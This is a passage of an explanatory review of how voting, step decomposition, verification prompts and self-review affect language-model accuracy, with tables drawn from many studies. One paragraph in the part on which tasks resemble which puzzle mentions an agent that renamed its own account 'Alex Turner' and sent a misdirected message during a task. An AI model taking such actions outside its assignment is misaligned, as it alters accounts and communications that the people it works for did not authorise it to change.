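Voting lowers accuracy on a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, as it does on final answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. If voting stops when one answer is 3 votes ahead, the right answer wins 23% of the time. If the required lead is 10, it wins less than 2% of the time, so the whole run almost always fails at this step, even if the model gets every other step right. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), another design for voting on steps, assumes that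 a model errs less than half the time and that its wrong answers differ, but neither assumption holds on a step like this.

The models usually chose the right move, and most of their mistakes came from writing down the new position. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave one checker out of a long run of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé note that transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi are easier to track because they are numbered. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

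A stricter format check might also have helped. MAKER's program rejected any position with a missing disk, and a similar program could reject any board with a missing or extra checker. The right answer could then win the vote even if the model gave it only one time in five. Pushkin and Abbé left such rejection rules out of their comparison and say it is unclear how well they would work against consistent errors. Counting checkers would not help when the wrong board looks legal, but their examples suggest that it would catch many of the mistakes.

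Difficulty can also vary between steps in tasks other than puzzles with identical pieces. Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, on chains of 16 arithmetic steps that all had the same form. It got about 5% of steps wrong on average, but the error rate varied sharply from one step to another. A single value of p can therefore be misleading even when every step has the same form.

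### Looking ahead and starting earlier

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, lets the model look slightly beyond one step. The program first asks for the next move several times, usually n times in a puzzle with n checkers of each colour. If all the replies agree, it accepts the move. Otherwise, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one.

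The two sequences overlap, so both contain a version of the move in question. The program discards any sequence that contradicts a move that has already won. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote, and the program continues until one version leads by 3 votes.

Starting earlier can help a model get a hard move right. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only 50% of the time when it started from the position just before that move. When it started one move earlier, it got both moves right 74% of the time, and its mistakes seem to have begun with the earlier move. That move is already settled, so the program discards the sequences that get it wrong, and nearly all the rest also get the hard move right. Each pair of votes then either goes to the right answer or splits evenly, so the right answer pulls ahead.

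The table compares the methods by the percentage of puzzles solved, mostly over 50 attempts. Qwen is Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One reply per move | Votes, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
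| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. This pattern makes sense if success depends on whether a puzzle contains a step that the model consistently gets wrong. If errors had accumulated evenly, every longer puzzle would have been harder.

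LEAD did worse than ordinary voting in one case, Qwen with 14 checkers of each colour. On the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen, the first replies often all agreed on a wrong move, so the program accepted it without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé therefore drew 70 replies for the initial vote on these puzzles, from a pool sampled in advance. They say accuracy would otherwise have been close to zero. LEAD can thus catch a wrong move only if at least one of the initial replies differs from it.

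Combining the overlapping sequences mattered most. When the researchers removed it, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour fell from 76% to zero. Asking for only as many moves as the vote needed, instead of eight, lowered the rate to 28%.

The method uses far more tokens than ordinary voting. With 16 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 used about 8.9 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.6 million for ordinary voting. With 17 checkers of each colour and the larger initial vote, it used 43.5 million.

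Different models found different steps hard, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models might also work. They did not try it.

### Which tasks resemble which puzzle

A task resembles the Tower of Hanoi if the same rule applies at every step, each step has one exact answer, and a short record contains everything the next step needs. Sinha and colleagues' running sum meets these conditions, and so does adding a column of payments to an account. These are also the tasks that ordinary software does most easily. The Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case even among puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its repeating structure often lets models get further than they do in River Crossing or on a Rubik's Cube, where there are more possible moves and the position is harder to track.

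Routine work with an occasional exception is closer to Checkers Jumping. A model might process hundreds of invoices correctly but apply the wrong tax rule to one kind of sale every time. The ambiguity in how much the baker "made" can also create a hard step, because a vote on whether to subtract the £20 can fail just as a vote on the final answer does.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested how finely to divide such work, using 40 artificial sales between countries. Working out the tax on each sale took five connected decisions, such as which country's rules applied. A single agent making all five decisions got 72% of cases right, five separate agents got 77%, and two intermediate arrangements each got 83%. The differences didn't meet the standard Santos set in advance, so they are only weak evidence that an intermediate division works best.

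Santos also inserted a false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and fell most where the work was most divided. The experiment didn't use voting, but a format check like MAKER's would have accepted the record.

Most agent work is unlike either puzzle. Two agents can fix the same software fault with different edits, so a program can't just count matching replies, and nobody can list all the steps beforehand. In Rahman and colleagues' agent runs, failures most often started with mistakes in reasoning and planning, but MAKER's prompt already supplied the reasoning and the plan. A minimal context may not suit agents either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that limiting the context made agents' success fall faster as tasks got longer, the opposite of the ledger result.

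An agent might still benefit from votes on selected steps. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, but according to Wang, Wen and colleagues, only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside its own record. Voting on those two actions would have required little extra computation, but it might not have stopped them if fresh samples had proposed the same actions.

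Dividing a task into steps may also matter less for stronger models when the task is short. Zhao, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used the previous answer. The model got the final answer right in 65 chains when it solved the whole chain in a single call, and in all 70 when it solved each problem in a separate call and every answer was checked. The checks may account for part of that difference. Chains of 16 problems are also too short for small error rates to compound much.

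## The case for verification prompts

A verification prompt gives the model the new task of checking what it has written, whereas voting repeats the original task. The model might get the check right after getting the answer wrong, either because checking is easier than solving or because the check leaves out the reasoning that went wrong.

### Easier to check than to find

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Reasoning can also be easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares solving a problem to finding a chain of deductions that connects the premises to the conclusion. To check a proposed chain, a model only has to judge whether each deduction is valid. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this difference "verification asymmetry".

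How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a solver who can find the only correct answer to a question can also check any proposed answer by comparing it with that one. But if a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than judging a borderline case. Checking simple arithmetic is about as hard as doing it, because checking 72 − 8 = 64 takes another subtraction or an addition.

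Verification prompts may not reduce factual errors either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models verify facts better than they generate them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. Earlier work it cites found no such advantage on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems, and human annotators marked the same steps. Each model agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. This is a weak test, though, because a model with 70% of its steps correct would agree with the annotators 70% of the time if it approved every step.

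### Asking for a review

Suppose a model treats a dozen as 10 when solving the baker's problem. It writes 6 × 10 = 60 rolls, 60 − 8 = 52 good rolls, 52 ÷ 4 = 13 bags, 13 × £3 = £39 and £39 − £20 = £19. The errors in steps 2 to 5 are inherited from step 1. To get from £19 to £28, a verification prompt must make the model detect the first error, keep the wrong 60 from influencing the check, and replace the answer.

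The simplest verification prompt tries to detect errors by asking the model to review its answer with the question and the whole draft still in view. The model may correct the value of a dozen to 12 and recalculate. It may instead confirm that 60 − 8 is 52 and 52 ÷ 4 is 13, and approve the answer of £19.

The wording of the verification prompt matters. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. If then asked to "find problems" with this answer, the model responds that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps its original answer if asked neutrally whether that answer is the most appropriate one.

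With neutral wording and a temperature of zero, a review raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge from 75.9% to 76.0% when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.5% when it gave its reasons first. Both gains are tiny, but the larger gain from giving reasons first would make sense if a model that commits to a verdict then writes reasons to justify it, as in the snowballing experiment.

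Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) turned the review into a loop in *Self-Refine*. One prompt asks the model for specific feedback on its draft, such as "Step 1 treats a dozen as 10, so use 12 and recalculate". Another asks it to revise the draft using that feedback. The loop runs up to four times. It is meant to detect the error and replace the answer, but it doesn't isolate the check, because the prompt for each new version contains all the earlier drafts. Madaan and colleagues kept them so that the model could learn from its mistakes.

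"Self-Refine" (2023) reports results that differ greatly between tasks. Judges preferred the refined version of GPT-4's dialogue responses 74.6% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4 and from 74.8% to 75.0% for ChatGPT, and stayed at 64.1% for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the mathematics problems. About 25% of its answers were wrong, so it flagged at most about a quarter of its errors.

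Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed refinements in mathematics and code optimisation and found that most failed because of faulty feedback. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of cases and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

### Working backward from the answer

Backward checking avoids asking the model to find the faulty step. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, set it out for arithmetic problems as follows:

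1. Sample several chains and collect their answers.
2. Add one of these answers to the problem as a fact, such as "The baker's profit is £19".
3. Replace a number in the problem with X and ask the model for X.
4. Repeat this for the other numbers and answers, several times each, and return the answer for which the model recovers the original numbers most often.

In symbols, the score of an answer a is

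score(a) = Σ_r Σ_i 1[x_{r,i}(a) = c_r]

where c_r is the hidden number and x_{r,i}(a) is the value the model gives for it on attempt i, assuming that a is right.

If the program hides the 6 trays and assumes a profit of £19, the model should work back to £39 in takings, 13 bags, 52 good rolls and 60 rolls in all. That makes 60 ÷ 12 = 5 trays, which doesn't match the hidden 6. A profit of £28 leads back to 72 rolls and 6 trays, so £28 scores higher. The method is meant to replace the answer, but it can do so only if at least one sampled chain reached £28.

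The backward question also partly isolates the check from the draft, because it contains the draft's answer but none of its steps. This doesn't help if the model still treats a dozen as 10. It then calculates 60 ÷ 10 = 6 trays and accepts the wrong answer, £19, but rejects the correct answer, £28, because it leads to 7.2 trays. Backward checking should therefore catch a one-off slip more reliably than an error the model makes consistently.

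With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, backward checking raised accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1% on GSM8K and by an average of 2.3 points across eight tests. The weaker code-davinci-001 gained less than 0.1 points on GSM8K. Both models are now of historical interest only.

Some numbers in a problem can't be recovered from its answer, such as the hours worked on Friday in Weng and colleagues' example about weekend pay. They therefore hide every number in turn. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead hide one "key condition", a number from the sentence closest in meaning to the question. Their method, ProCo, accepts the answer if the model recovers that number. If not, the model is given the original question again, with a hint that the answer is probably not the rejected one. ProCo runs up to three rounds of checks and corrections.

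For the baker, the key condition might be the £20 for ingredients. If the model uses the right value for a dozen this time, it calculates £48 in takings, finds that a £19 profit would mean £29 in costs rather than £20, and rejects £19. The hint then steers the model away from £19 but doesn't mention the dozen, so the next attempt can start from the same wrong value.

The table shows the accuracy Wu and colleagues reported in 2024. The plain review told the model to find mistakes in its previous answer. MATH is a set of competition problems.

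| Model | Test | One chain | Plain review | ProCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AQuA | 51.3% | 48.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MATH | 37.9% | 27.6% | 41.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | GSM8K | 74.4% | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | AQuA | 49.2% | 44.4% | 54.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MATH | 28.4% | 21.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.6% |

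Wu and colleagues' main reported gain for GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, 14.1 points, is measured against the plain review, which had lowered the model's accuracy on all three tests. Measured against a single chain, the average gain is 8.7 points. The gain is largest on AQuA, where the questions are multiple choice, so ruling out a wrong option helps even a model that is guessing.

ProCo did better than the plain review mainly because it spoiled fewer right answers. On GSM8K, the plain review corrected 7.6% of answers and spoiled 9.1%, while ProCo corrected 8.2% and spoiled 2.5%. (ProCo's net gain of 5.7 points on these figures is smaller than the 8.5 in the table, perhaps because they come from different runs.) Preserving right answers matters more as models improve, because a model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could correct.

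*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) tests a later variant, in which the model is given a problem with an answer, which can be random, and asked to check that answer before solving the problem. The paper reports better results for reasoning models with almost no extra computation. If a random answer is enough, part of the benefit must come from working backward from the answer, since the model has no draft in which to detect an error.

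### Answering the check without the draft

Chain-of-Verification, introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), is the method most directly concerned with isolation. The model writes a draft, plans questions that test the draft's claims, answers them, and writes a final version using the answers. In the isolated versions, the prompt for answering contains the questions but not the draft. The final prompt shows the draft next to the new answers, which are labeled as coming from "another source".

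In the baker example, a good verification question would be "How many rolls are in a dozen?" The model is more likely to answer 12 if the prompt doesn't contain the draft's 60. The final step can then replace the 60 and everything that depends on it.

The method can still fail at the planning stage, where the model sees the draft. If the model copies a wrong number from the draft into the question "What is 60 − 8?", it will correctly answer 52 and miss the error. Wu and colleagues left the method out of their arithmetic tests because they considered it unsuitable. In their factual tests, it raised GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions from 40.3% to 43.4%, though ProCo reached 48.0%.

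Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions on Llama 65B. The versions differ in what the model has in its context while it answers the checking questions. The tasks included listing people of a given profession born in a given city (based on Wikidata), listing members of a Wikipedia category, and writing short biographies. The table shows the percentage of listed names or stated facts that were correct.

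| Version | In view when answering the checks | Wikidata lists | Category lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | No checks | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | Draft and all the questions | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | All the questions | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | One question at a time | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with a separate comparison | One question at a time | not reported | not reported | 71.4% |

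Comparing the joint and two-step versions shows the effect of isolation most clearly, because the main difference is that the two-step version removes the draft from the prompt. Precision was higher with the two-step version on both kinds of list. Also putting each question in its own prompt made no consistent difference.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 56 Wikidata questions and the final lists were short. Based on the averages per list, the joint version produced about 23 right names and 55 wrong ones in total, and the two-step version produced about 21 right and 38 wrong.

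The largest gain on biographies came from an extra prompt asking the model to compare each new answer with the draft and label it consistent or inconsistent. The model has to see both to do this. So the evidence favours hiding the draft while the model answers a checking question, then showing it again for the comparison.

The checking questions were also easier than the original task. Only about 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. Checking whether Hillary Clinton was born in New York only requires recalling her birthplace, while listing politicians born there requires finding people who fit.

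The form of the verification question matters too. On the category lists, open questions led to 22% precision in the factored version, compared with 19% for yes/no questions. In the joint version, both led to 15%. A yes/no question can put the original error back into a prompt that was isolated from it. ChatGPT gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birthday of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, but answered yes when asked whether it was 27 July.

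Precision rose partly because claims were deleted. The average Wikidata draft had 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. The two-step version left 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong, so it removed about a third of the correct names along with most of the wrong ones. Biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. Multiplying the average number of facts by the share that were correct gives about 9.3 correct and 7.3 wrong facts per draft, and 8.8 correct and 3.5 wrong after the version with the separate comparison.

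### When the wrong draft stays in view

Newer reasoning models can also do worse when they see a wrong draft. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 of them on problems that strong models only sometimes solved. They put a wrong solution in the prompt and told the model to verify it before writing its own. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.8%, and Qwen3-32B's from 54.8% to 31.3%. GPT-5's accuracy fell less, from 87.5% to 81.7%, as did Gemini 3 Pro's, from 94.2% to 90.4%.

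Detecting the error did not always restore accuracy. On most tests, accuracy remained lower even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also analyzed only the runs in which the model itself had correctly rejected the draft. In those runs, GPT-OSS-20B solved 16.4% of the selected HMMT 2024 problems, compared with 40.2% when it started fresh. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly or fully recovered.

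In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the solutions models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than the solutions they wrote from scratch. This suggests that the draft influences a model's approach even if the model doesn't copy the answer.

These experiments measure how much a draft that is always wrong hurts performance. In other tests by Cheng and colleagues, correct drafts generally improved performance. Hiding every draft would therefore discard useful work, which is another reason to isolate only the check from the draft.

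Models may also be less likely to correct errors in their own output than in text from an outside source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserted the same errors into both. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the outside text.

A fresh conversation might avoid this problem, but the direct evidence is weak. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in the original session.

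The fresh review was clearly better than the second same-session review, but its lead over the single same-session review could easily be due to chance. Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs. The fresh-session reviews were also in English, while the original-session reviews were in Korean. More rounds may not help even in a fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a second round of review raised false alarms by 62%.

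Checking a claim in isolation from the draft can't remove a mistake that comes from the model's weights. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both rely on the same memory that produced the draft. Suppose a model writes that a dozen is 10. A fresh prompt may bring out the right number if something earlier in the text caused the error, but probably not if the model has learned that a dozen is 10.

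### Did the baselines get as many calls?

All four methods call the model several times, while the main baseline for each was a single answer. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra computation, which a program could have used for voting instead.

| Method | Calls per question | Comparison with several samples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Up to 9 | Against four separate drafts |
| Backward checking | 55 or more with five different answers | Combined with self-consistency |
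| ProCo | Up to 7, plus any call to choose the key condition | Against a vote over three chains |
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | 3, plus one per checking question | None |

Madaan and colleagues found that people preferred Self-Refine's output to all four of ChatGPT's separate drafts. This is good evidence that revision improves writing more than resampling does, but it is weak evidence about errors in a chain of calculations.

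Backward checking compares unfavourably with voting. On GSM8K, self-consistency alone raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 60.8% to 78.0%, four times the gain from backward checking. When Weng and colleagues used backward checks to choose between the two most common answers, accuracy rose only to 78.3%. Across all eight tests, adding the checks raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 points over voting alone.

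ProCo has the strongest evidence on reasoning tasks. It was more accurate than a vote over three chains on both GSM8K and the everyday-knowledge test, and used fewer tokens. But three chains is a weak baseline, since self-consistency usually needs five or ten to produce most of its benefit. Wu and colleagues chose three to match ProCo's maximum number of rounds, although each round can include both a check and a new answer.

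Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare Chain-of-Verification with repeated sampling at an equal number of model calls. The average Wikidata draft contained three or four names, so checking each one separately would take six or seven calls in all. With the same number of calls, a program could have sampled several lists and kept only the names that appeared in most of them, which might also have removed many of the wrong names.

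## Whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes

Since 2023, sceptics have argued that a model reviewing its own work often changes more answers from right to wrong than the reverse. They think the model needs information about correctness that it did not generate itself.

### What the sceptics found

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again with the review included in the prompt. Each question got up to two rounds of review. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on the full tests and GPT-4's on samples of 200 questions. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For the last column, software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the reviews once an answer was correct.

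| Model | Test | One answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Self-review lowered accuracy in all four cases without the answer key and raised it in all four with the key. The gains with the key have little practical use, because someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them. Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had also used the key, and Huang and colleagues found that their gains vanished without it.

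The stopping rule can make guessing look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it hadn't tried whenever the software rejected an answer, two rounds would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

Some other gains came from a poor first prompt. On a task where the model has to include a list of given words in its text, Self-Refine's original prompts raised the score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues wrote a clearer first prompt, which scored 81.8% with no review. Adding Self-Refine's review lowered the score to 75.1%.

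Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found the same two faults in several well-known studies. They concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that a model could correct itself on general tasks by prompting it for feedback on its own answers. They made an exception for tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as combining four numbers to make 24, or checking a list of names one at a time as Chain-of-Verification does. In their account, models can usually revise an answer well when given reliable feedback, but they struggle to produce it for their own work.

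These results come from models that their developers have long since replaced. The wording of the prompts also caused some of the drop in accuracy. Llama 2's GSM8K accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% after one review when the prompt told it to "report any serious problems", but only to 58% when the prompt just asked it to verify the answer and explain. Still, none of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues compared raised accuracy for Llama 2 or GPT-4 Turbo.

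### Finding the mistake

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, another study of models from that period, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and keeping track of shuffled objects, and labelled the first error, if any, in each. GPT-4 did best of the five models they tested, but it found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 53% of chains. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks that people labelled, so the errors weren't obscure.

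To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake once its location was known, Tyen and colleagues cut each chain just before its first error, had the model write a different step there, and let it continue. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Cutting at a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. Knowing where the first error was helped a lot, but most wrong answers stayed wrong.

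Checking every step separately found more errors but also flagged more error-free chains. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in about 40% of error-free ten-step chains.

More recent work suggests that finding the first error is still hard. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate it in students' solutions even when given a reference solution. One reason, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is that a wrong step can look acceptable until its consequences appear. Suppose a model writes that the baker has "6 × 12 = 72 rolls to sell" and then divides 72 by 4. A checker may accept the first line because the multiplication is right, and object only to the second, which ignores the burned rolls.

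### When a review raises accuracy

A review raises accuracy only if it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Let a be the accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers it fixes, and b the share of right answers it breaks. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab, which is the same as

a < f / (f + b)

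The same checker can help a weak solver and harm a strong one. In Tyen and colleagues' shuffled-objects task, restarting from the labelled error fixed 44% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones. It could break right answers because some chains had reached them despite a mistake. At these rates, a solver with 500 right answers out of 1,000 would gain about 220 and lose about 33, raising its accuracy from 50% to about 69%. A solver with 990 right answers would gain about 4 and lose about 66, so its accuracy would fall from 99% to about 93%. Restarting would help solvers below roughly 87% accuracy and harm those above it, though this threshold is uncertain because the 6.7% represents only 3 of 45 chains.

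The formula also explains why the answer key helped in Huang and colleagues' experiment. With the key, revision stopped once an answer was right, so b was zero and fixing even one wrong answer was a net gain.

If f and b stay constant between rounds, repeated reviews move accuracy toward f / (f + b). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) develops a similar theory, in which accuracy approaches a limit. A model that starts above the limit loses accuracy with each round, as GPT-4 did on GSM8K.

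f and b also vary between models. A strong model may be less likely to abandon a right answer, but the few mistakes it makes may be harder to fix. Researchers therefore have to measure both rates for each model and task.

### Easy to check, and not so easy

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) did this with much newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One of their tasks was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model is given clauses such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and has to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses.

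The table shows accuracy before and after a review. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, and Stav and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions from it. The Gemini Pro row shows results for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
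|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

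All five models improved on satisfiability problems, and the reviews rarely introduced errors. Mistral changed a right answer to a wrong one on 2.1% of the problems, and the other models did so on 0.4% or fewer.

On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers and changed them from wrong to right on 12.75% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.25%. It therefore corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and lost about 38% of its right ones. By the formula, a review with those rates helps only a model whose accuracy is below 34%, and Haiku's was 35%.

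A model's accuracy can rise even if it hasn't found its mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku seemed to be guessing again more than checking its answers. It changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its score rose by 2.5 points only because it had so few right answers to begin with.

Stav and colleagues also tested the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and game, though only five of the gains were statistically significant. In Codenames, where the model gives one-word clues, Haiku replaced its clue about 99% of the time and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

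Stav and colleagues tested whether ease of checking explains the differences by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. A review tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). On average, it raised scores by 7.9 points on word sorting and lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendation.

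The prompts may account for part of the gains. On BBEH's open-answer questions, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", whereas the later prompts included instructions to examine and write out reasoning, so some of the improvement could come from using a chain of thought. On satisfiability, only the review prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one. A fairer test would put that instruction in the first prompt too, as Huang and colleagues' word-list experiment suggests.

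### Detecting, locating and correcting

A model that suspects an answer is wrong may not be able to find the error, and if it does find the error, it may not be able to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li used old models and had them review only the answers they had got wrong. In the last column, the prompt included the model's own guess at where the error was.

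| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with a guess at the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude detected only a tenth of its errors but corrected slightly more of them than GPT-3.5 did. This is possible because a review prompt also gives the model another attempt at the problem, and the new answer can be correct even if the model never identifies the old mistake. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret, since a model that labelled every answer wrong would score 100% on this test.

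Guesses at the error's location lowered the correction rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Li states that they hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with a guess and 5 without. The contrast with Tyen and colleagues' restarts is plausible because the restarts used labelled error locations, while a wrong guess directs the model to a step that may be fine.

Li also argues that strong models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. When the models classified their own errors, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The idea is plausible, but DeepSeek's low correction rate is based on just 30 attempts, five of which succeeded.

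*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) used a looser measure, counting any change of answer as a detection. The share of new answers that were wrong ranged from 53% to 94% across experiments on self-review and debates between copies of a model, and from 65% to 89% in self-review alone. GPT-4.1 changed its answer to 22% of GPQA-Diamond questions, about two thirds of the new answers were wrong, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%.

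Extra rounds can improve accuracy even when most changes end in a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that they can't, but in one of their debates, accuracy on AIME problems rose by 8.5 points even though 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer.

The number of right answers lost matters most, and the figure Nilayam and colleagues give for it is doubtful. They report that fewer than 2% of changes replaced a right answer. But if a third of GPT-4.1's changes on GPQA-Diamond ended in a right answer, those changes added about 7 points to its score. The score still fell by 2 points, so the model must have lost about 9. Unreadable answers could explain some of that loss, but the reported failure rate is below 6%, so the review must have replaced far more right answers than they report.

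### Checks that reasoning models make unprompted

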